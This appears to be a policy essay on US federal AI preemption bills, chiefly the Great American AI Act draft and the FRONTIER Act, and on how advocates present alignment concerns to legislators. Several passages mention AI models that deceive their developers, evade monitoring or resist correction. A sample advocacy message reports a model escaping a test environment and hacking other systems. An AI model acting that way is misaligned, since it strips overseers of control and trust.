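The courts would have decided how far the ceiling reached. "Specifically regulating" has no settled meaning, because Congress has never used the phrase in a preemption clause. A judge could read it narrowly, as blocking only laws that mention development. Bullock expects a broader reading that would block any law a company could obey only by changing how it builds a model. He cites the meat inspection case, in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain pork as a command to slaughterhouses. If the justices had allowed the ban, any state could have regulated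 slaughterhouses by calling its rule a sales law.

**Duration.** The bar on state laws would have ended three years after enactment. Trahan's office argued that this deadline would keep Congress engaged. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time, but Obernolte's summary gives an expiration date only for the preemption section. If the summary is right, the draft does well on this check because the duties would have outlasted the bar.

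Three years is still a long time in AI. If the president had signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the first audits would have been due a year later, and states would have had to wait until 2030 to enforce new rules on development. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as more capable models created new dangers. Congress might also have extended the restriction on states.

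**Enforcement and funding.** A company that violated the frontier rules could have been fined up to $1 million a day, or up to $30 million for leaving its framework unpublished for 30 days. The draft would have authorized up to $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small Commerce Department office that would have run the system, but Congress would have had to appropriate the money separately. Trahan's office called $100 million an order of magnitude more than the center's current $15 million, but it is a little under seven times as much.

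Bullock found two gaps in enforcement. The draft made clear that a company could be fined for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but not what would happen if the auditor found its safeguards inadequate. It also protected employees only if they reported a violation of federal law, so an engineer who told the government about a dangerous but legal training run would have had no federal protection. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both problems.

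The draft's savings clause preserved laws that apply generally, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy, along with product liability claims and state rules on the use or deployment of AI. Houchin said states would keep the ability to protect children, but the draft made that less certain. For example, Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act regulates the operators of chatbots. If an operator could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a regulation of development. A parent's lawsuit against a chatbot company would have been less likely to be preempted than a state statute regulating how the company's chatbot behaves.

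By these checks, "safety as cover" is a poor description of the draft. Its frontier duties were stronger in important respects than any state's, and they would apparently have lasted longer than its limits on the states. But the sponsors asked for much more preemption than those duties required. Bullock similarly calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but would still have voted against it as written.

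### Who objected, and to what

Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules. He called preemption a "generational mistake," and ARI ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but rejected the exchange of safety provisions for preemption, telling Roll Call that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

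Steinhauser's rule is the breadth check stated as a principle, and it suggests a compromise. If Congress blocked only state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, and replaced them with stronger federal versions, his objection would be much weaker. Carson might still object. He argued that states have acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, so any limit on state laws would worry him, however closely it matched the federal duties.

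Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Worker advocates said preemption would take away tools that states were already using. The sponsors had included a workforce title that provided for new research on jobs and required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Workers would have learned why they were losing their jobs, but the title would not have limited what employers could do. Bullock expects the draft to block state rules including California privacy regulations on automated decisions, which can affect workers much more directly.

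House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Bullock replies that almost every other federal bill was weaker, which could be true even if the draft was inadequate. The Democrats also had a political reason to distance themselves from the draft, because Trahan's agreement with Obernolte conflicted with the AI agenda they were preparing for the midterms.

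People who wanted less regulation also criticized the draft. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, and the Washington Examiner found opposition from industry groups. These critics would have had little reason to resist the safety provisions if the provisions had been only a cover for limiting regulation.

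### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act instead of the whole package. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the act as legislative text for one part of the draft. The table below applies the five checks to both versions, and its right-hand column follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

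| Check | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor or ceiling | Ceiling on rules for developing any AI model | Ceiling on frontier transparency, audit and incident rules |
| Breadth | State laws blocked on many more subjects than the federal duties cover | State laws blocked on roughly the same subjects as the federal duties |
| Duration | Preemption ends after three years | No end date given |
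| Enforcement and funding | Up to $1 million a day; $100 million a year authorized | Up to $1 million per violation per day, plus emergency orders; no funding given |
| Savings clause | General laws, common-law claims, rules on use and deployment | General laws, rules on use and deployment, laws protecting minors, states' own purchasing and use |

The sponsors' largest concession was to narrow the preemption. They also explicitly protected laws on minors, so Idaho's chatbot law would be much less likely to be preempted. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, welcomed the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. ARI called the bill an improvement but still objected to the preemption. It also complained that whistleblowers now had no way to report violations. The sponsors had removed the whistleblower section, which critics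 of the June draft had asked them to strengthen.

Some of the new text addresses the alignment concern more strongly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores the clause on models that deceive their developers to its definition of a critical safety incident, which still includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." This revives, in a different form, a power that California's legislators gave up after SB 1047. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. An auditor who discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

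This power comes with limits on the federal government. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and the company could challenge an order in court. An action like the one against Fable 5 would have to follow this procedure if officials cited such a risk as the reason. These limits reduce official discretion but give companies a fair process, which may make the power easier for legislators to accept.

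Other details favor the companies. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an auditor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Smaller companies above a lower threshold would need only a yearly check that they had followed their own frameworks. Officials could raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods let a company train a model as dangerous as the covered ones with a tenth of the computing, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover that model.

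The standard auditors would apply is also open to dispute. They would accept safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. But most of the benefits might go to the company and its customers, while the damage could fall on anyone.

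Auditors have better incentives under the FRONTIER Act than under Illinois's law, but they are still imperfect. Under both, the company pays its own auditor, and an auditor known for leniency may attract more clients. The FRONTIER Act counters this by requiring Commerce to revoke an auditor's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a fix. But the bill also shields licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be strict.

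According to the summary, the bill would stop states from imposing "new" obligations, which might suggest that existing laws survive. But the summary also lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Unless the final text is clearer, companies and states could spend years in court over which laws still apply.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it, and Democrats will then control the House committees that would take up any successor.

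The revision is evidence of which arguments persuaded the sponsors. Within seven weeks of hearing that the preemption was too broad and threatened child-safety laws, they narrowed it and exempted those laws. They did not accept the argument that states should remain free to set stricter frontier rules. As with the moratorium, concern for children led to a concession that the general case for states' authority did not. The sponsors may also have wanted a shorter bill that could pass before the midterms, but that would not explain the exemption for child-safety laws.

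### The White House framework and Senator Blackburn's bill

The White House had made its own proposal to Congress in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it would override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome" national standard. States could still enforce general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection, and decide where AI infrastructure may be built and how their own agencies use AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the administration calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon."

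The June draft divided authority in much the same way, with the federal government regulating development and the states regulating use. In return, Obernolte and Trahan proposed that Congress offer audits and daily fines, while the White House wanted the national standard to be as light as possible, so its framework does worse on breadth. "Undue" is also harder to apply than "development," because a judge or official has to decide how much burden is too much.

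The "safety as cover" charge also fits the White House framework poorly, because the administration openly said it wanted lighter regulation. The charge has some merit when applied to the exemption for children, which, like the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, covers "laws of general applicability." That phrase may not include a state law written specifically for AI chatbots. A legislator who supported the framework because it appeared to protect children could find that it preserved only older, general laws.

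Sen. Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists among the broader proposals for a national framework, would override conflicting state laws. How much it would block depends on how courts define a conflict. If they struck down only state laws that a company could not obey along with the federal one, the bill would work much like a floor, with states free to set stricter rules. If they also struck down state laws that obstruct the federal law's purpose, it could work like a ceiling and block stricter rules. A sponsor who wants a floor should say so in the bill's text.

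### Chatbots and the pairing of child safety with preemption

Child safety provisions are attractive to combine with preemption because so few legislators want to vote against them. By June 2026, members of Congress had introduced five major bills on chatbots, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists as the CHAT, GUARD, SAFE BOTs, Youth AI Privacy and CHATBOT Acts. States have moved faster, and by July at least 14 had enacted laws on companion chatbots, by Brennen's count.

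Suppose Congress passed a bill that required chatbots to check users' ages and also blocked every state law on AI. Even if the child-safety provisions were excellent, with a well-funded agency and heavy fines, the bill would still remove state rules on frontier models, hiring and insurance without replacing them. Supporters could truthfully call it the strongest child-safety law in the country, even though it reduced AI regulation overall. The criticism that safety is being used as cover would be fairest in this case, because protections for one group would be winning votes for deregulation on unrelated subjects.

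By contrast, the June draft regulated frontier models but put some child-safety laws at risk. Bullock thinks this was bad politics as well as bad policy, because it gave a large and well-organized group of parents a reason to oppose a bill about something else. A narrow bill therefore has a practical advantage for advocates worried about catastrophic risk, since it gives people who don't object to its main purpose fewer reasons to oppose it.

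### When an industry helps write the safety bill

Safety provisions can also be combined with limits on regulation without preemption. A company can help write a state safety bill and use the definitions and exemptions to keep its own products largely outside it. The law would then add a duty with little practical effect on the company, and legislators who had just acted on the subject might see little need to return to it.

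Industry involvement does not by itself make a law weak. A bail-industry group helped draft Idaho's strict transparency law, but that law regulated software that threatened the business of the group's members, whereas a chatbot company that drafts a chatbot law is writing rules for itself.

The important choices in such a law are often in its definitions. For example, a bill might cover only products "designed primarily for companionship." It would then not protect a teenager who confided in a general-purpose assistant every night, even if the assistant behaved exactly like a companion. A bill might also apply only when a company has "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. A company that never asked users their ages could then avoid most of its duties.

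Legislators can have good-faith reasons for exemptions like these. Without some limit, a law aimed at artificial companions could apply to a bank's customer service chatbot or a voice assistant that sets timers. An age check on every product would also make adults hand over personal data. A better-drafted exemption would depend on how a product behaves, so that the law would cover a general assistant once it offered continuing emotional or romantic conversation to a minor.

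Comparing a company's proposed text with the enacted law can show how much influence the company had. If legislators copied an exemption word for word and the company's main product falls within it, that is good evidence that the company shaped the law to its advantage, but weaker evidence that the legislators knew what the exemption would do. Many state legislators have few staff and little technical help, and may accept a ready-made definition because nobody else has offered one.

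## Choices in communicating alignment concerns

Legislators who accept ready-made wording from companies may also accept it from people worried about alignment. Those people must decide which danger to describe first, whose values to appeal to, how precisely to word the request, and what to concede on state law. There is good evidence for only some of these choices.

### Starting with catastrophe or with present harms

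An advocate who starts with catastrophic risk tells the legislator at once why this subject needs its own law. Rules on chatbots and minors would not make a company check whether its models can evade monitoring. A legislator who discovers the larger worry later may also feel misled.

However, the legislator may not see what to do about a catastrophe. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text on extinction, Oldenburg and Papyshev found only one remedy, a global "off switch" for AI development, which no state can enact. Describing AI as immensely powerful can also strengthen the case against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the common claim that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race. A legislator who accepts that claim may respond to a warning about AI's power by wanting America to build it first.

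An advocate could instead start with a harm the legislator already recognizes, such as a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm. The advocate could explain that the developer did not intend this and failed to prevent it, then ask what would happen if a system with similar flaws could resist correction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues for another connection, that today's harms can make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. The danger is that the legislator then passes a chatbot law that does nothing about loss of control.

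Evidence of what AI systems have done may help communicate alignment concerns more than a new moral appeal would. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the chance that AI destroys humanity, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and cause and effect. Two guests who both considered extinction unacceptable disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Disputes about AI companionship depended more on values and definitions. Legislators may reason differently from podcast guests, but the finding fits the Engagious focus groups, where a real incident seemed to persuade conservatives more than executives' warnings had.

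Making a danger vivid does not always win support for a remedy. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 participants, in which some people worked with an AI system to write a story about a policy failure disrupting their own lives, while others read a story by an expert. The personal stories made both risks tested, cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, feel closer by a little under 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). But support for the related policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and only 0.16 for science funding. Neither experiment concerned AI risk, but the results suggest that an advocate who has made losing control of AI feel real still has to argue for a particular law.

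### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think that leading with catastrophic risks does harm. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the real dangers include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios." Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

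Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts individuals from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance.

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
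| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

One group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

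The headlines about extinction raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both studies that used that scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In Study 1, participants who read them also rated AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. The only sign that the headlines might lower concern came from Study 2, where ratings of how significant immediate harms would be dropped by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the larger Study 3, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could be due to chance. Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

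*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking the experiment as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true," because Hanna and Bender were also complaining about regulators. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee has limited time for hearings. If it moves three of its ten annual hearings from hiring discrimination to frontier models, discrimination gets less attention even if every member cares about it as much as before. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that the experiment counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open its effects on agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The experiment also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, not to years of news coverage.

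Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that the European Commission's documents from 2021 dealt with proven risks and did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that AI executives had signed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to water down the AI Act.

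The order of events is only weak evidence of a link. If Kayser-Bril means the digital omnibus, the Commission proposed it more than two years after the speech. EU legislators adopted the act's duties on hiring and credit after the speech, and later justified the delay by citing late technical standards. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem with the claim that talk of extinction produced hype and investment, since ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear.

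Senate hearings offer some evidence of what occupies legislators' attention. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed six hearings from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that senators neglected present harms while focusing on AI's promised benefits, its supposed inevitability and national rivalry. The study gives more support to the claim that industry witnesses shaped the discussion than to the claim that talk of extinction did. A better test of the claim about extinction would compare the hearing time, staff, grants and enforcement devoted to present harms before and after extinction became a common subject.

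### Whether such talk helps large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially prone to capture because policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant companies. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state AI committees, found that industry had disproportionate weight and that the committees rarely considered slowing or refusing AI.

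Critics disagree about why AI companies talk about catastrophe. Kayser-Bril thinks they do it to avoid regulation, while David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, thought Anthropic did it to obtain regulation. In October 2025 he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

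The frontier bills fit neither account well. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that much of the industry fought California's SB 1047, although the bill covered only a narrow class of advanced models. Companies hoping to replace other rules with rules on catastrophe should have welcomed it. Sacks's complaint about startups doesn't describe SB 53 well, because its main duties fall on large developers. Still, SB 53 required Anthropic to do little that was new, and a legislator has good reason to ask what a bill would change at the companies supporting it.

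Companies can also use safety work to argue that no law is needed. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that privacy tools, bias controls, evaluations and alignment techniques can also be used to influence the law. Legislators who have just seen an impressive safety test may feel less need to make such tests mandatory.

Independent advocates have an advantage over AI companies in warning of catastrophe. When a company gives the warning, *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) puts the obvious response as "Then why are you racing to build it?" Advocates can avoid that question by disclosing who pays for their work, bringing witnesses with no stake in an AI company, and asking for a duty that leading developers would find burdensome.

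### Borrowing the language of liberty

Alignment concerns are partly about control, so an advocate can honestly express them in terms that appeal to people who distrust concentrated power. If people cannot correct or shut down a powerful system, they have lost some of their freedom. If only one company or government agency can control it, everyone else depends on that body's restraint. Many experts also worry about concentrated power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most. Power centralization came second at 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

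Libertarian critics warn that regulation itself can concentrate power dangerously. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that authority acquired to manage hypothetical risks "tends to persist and expand." According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, its analyst Adam Thierer believes experimentation should continue unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should address specific abuses. For existential risk, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) recommends continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies.

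The concern about speech and computing has a practical basis. A rule against dangerous model outputs requires somebody to decide which information is too dangerous to provide. A limit on training requires officials to know who operates large computing clusters, and a limit strict enough to stop every dangerous project could require extensive surveillance. When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Within a year, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials had become alarmed about AI's capabilities and assigned new reviews to the renamed office.

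Dean Ball, one of these critics and the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that he shares some concerns about where AI could lead, but fears that with regulation we will "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic." An advocate speaking to someone with this view could propose narrow powers that apply only to companies above a high threshold, with orders that expire and can be reviewed by a court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have these features.

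Liberty language has two drawbacks. A legislator persuaded by it may decide that the remedy is a right to compute, which would make it harder for the state to restrict a dangerous training run. The words can also come to mean less. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman's finding that technology executives repeatedly described privacy to a Senate committee as users' control over what they disclose. This let companies say truthfully that they cared about privacy while doing little to improve it. "Human control of AI" could similarly come to mean an employee who approves a thousand automated decisions a day without reading them. An advocate should therefore specify who must be able to stop a system and who will check that they can.

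### Broad words or a named duty

A broad request for "safety" lets people with different concerns support the same bill. Parents may be worried about chatbots, unions about workplace accidents, and researchers about loss of control. Jacobson and colleagues saw the same advantage in defining a problem vaguely.

But broad wording can also lead to a weak law. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have exploited loose definitions of safety to depart from established military standards. Opponents of regulation dislike vagueness too. According to *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*, Ball warned in 2024 that SB 1047's unclear safety obligations could give agencies unpredictable discretion.

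Three measures show that vagueness about the problem and vagueness about the duty have different effects.

| Measure | Problem | Legal wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho's law on pretrial software | Broad: nobody can see inside the "black box" | Precise: documents open to the public, with no exception for trade secrets | Passed unanimously |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise on state AI laws | Specific: harm to children and performers | Vague: state laws survive if they impose no "undue or disproportionate burden" | Collapsed in about a day |
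| California's SB 53 | Specific: includes deception and loss of control | Precise about what to publish, but sets no required level of safety | Passed by large majorities |

The Idaho case shows that sponsors can describe a problem broadly and still write a strict duty, though Idaho's unanimous votes came only after an amendment. The compromise shows that naming a popular, specific problem does not make up for vague protection, at least when opponents have time to read the text. SB 53 shows that a precisely worded duty can still be weak. These cases cannot show how often any of this happens.

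An advocate can use broad language to open a conversation, but should put a precise duty in writing before anyone drafts the bill. However, some allies who would sign a letter about "safety" will object to the particular duty, and opponents will have something definite to attack.

### What to concede on state law

The case for accepting preemption is that a federal duty would protect people in every state, including those whose legislatures will never act. An advocate who rejects any limit on state legislation may end up with no federal law.

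The case for refusing is that states would be unable to respond to new dangers while Congress stalled, as critics of the Great American AI Act draft argued. A federal duty also depends on officials willing to enforce it. NYU Stern's *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* describes the administration's approach as minimizing as many current or proposed regulations as possible.

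Economic theory gives another reason for caution about a deal that lets states regulate only the uses of AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both, then the developer chooses its level of safety, and then the specialist does. In the model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, plausibly because the developer does less when it expects the specialist to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance together. Real companies also respond to lawsuits and publicity, so the result warns of a possible effect rather than predicting it.

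Advocates could take a middle position by following Brendan Steinhauser's rule and accepting only as much preemption as the federal duties make up for. The five checks can help them judge this. They also have to judge whether a better offer is likely. Democrats' control of Congress from January 2027 may improve the terms, but waiting leaves companies without a federal duty while their models become more capable.

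### Rewriting a plea for AI safety

The following invented message to a member of Congress is typical of a general plea:

> AI is becoming dangerously powerful. Please support strong AI safety legislation before it is too late.

The member could satisfy this request by voting for a study commission, voluntary standards, or an age check for chatbots combined with a ban on all state AI laws. A more useful version would be:

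> This year an OpenAI model escaped a closed test environment and hacked other systems. Please support a law requiring the largest AI developers to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if a model escapes their control or deceives them to avoid monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. The department and state attorneys general should both be able to fine a company that fails to report. The law should set a national minimum and let states require more.

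The duty is incident reporting, and "even if nobody is hurt" covers cases that SB 53's rule on loss of control leaves out. The condition about catastrophic risk means companies don't have to report every minor error. Naming two enforcers prevents one administration from ending enforcement alone. The last sentence asks for a minimum standard that states can exceed, so the member cannot claim to have met the request by voting for a law that stops states from going further.

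An advocate willing to accept some preemption could replace the last sentence with this one:

> The law may replace state rules on reporting these incidents, but it should leave all other state AI laws in force.

The rewritten message is a narrower request than the original seems to be. Reporting would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and an advocate who wants outside testing or a power to suspend releases would have to ask for that separately. But the member's staff can compare this request with a bill line by line, and the advocate can tell whether an amendment has removed part of what they asked for.

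### Advice from evidence and advice from judgment

Some of the advice above has support from experiments or legislative records, and some is only a reasonable guess.

| Advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Do not avoid catastrophic risk for fear of making the public care less about present harms | Evidence: three randomized experiments, though they measured only immediate reactions |
| Argue for the remedy as well as the danger | Indirect evidence: two randomized experiments on other subjects |
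| Describe a real incident instead of relying on executives' warnings | Weak evidence: focus groups that heard scripts with several differences |
| Start with a present harm and move to loss of control | Judgment |
| Use liberty language with legislators who distrust government | Judgment: surveys show some support for free speech in AI policy, but nobody appears to have tested this use |
| Name the duty, the enforcer and the effect on state law | Judgment, based on how loosely worded measures turned out |
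| Accept preemption only where federal duties match or exceed the state laws they replace | Judgment about political prospects and future risks |

Advocacy groups could test some of these judgments with little extra work. A group planning to write to 400 state legislators could send the general plea to a random half and a precise request to the rest. It could then compare how many in each half agreed to a meeting, asked for bill text or sponsored a bill containing the duty. Sponsorship would be the most informative result because it shows more commitment than the clicks that Schiff and Schiff counted.
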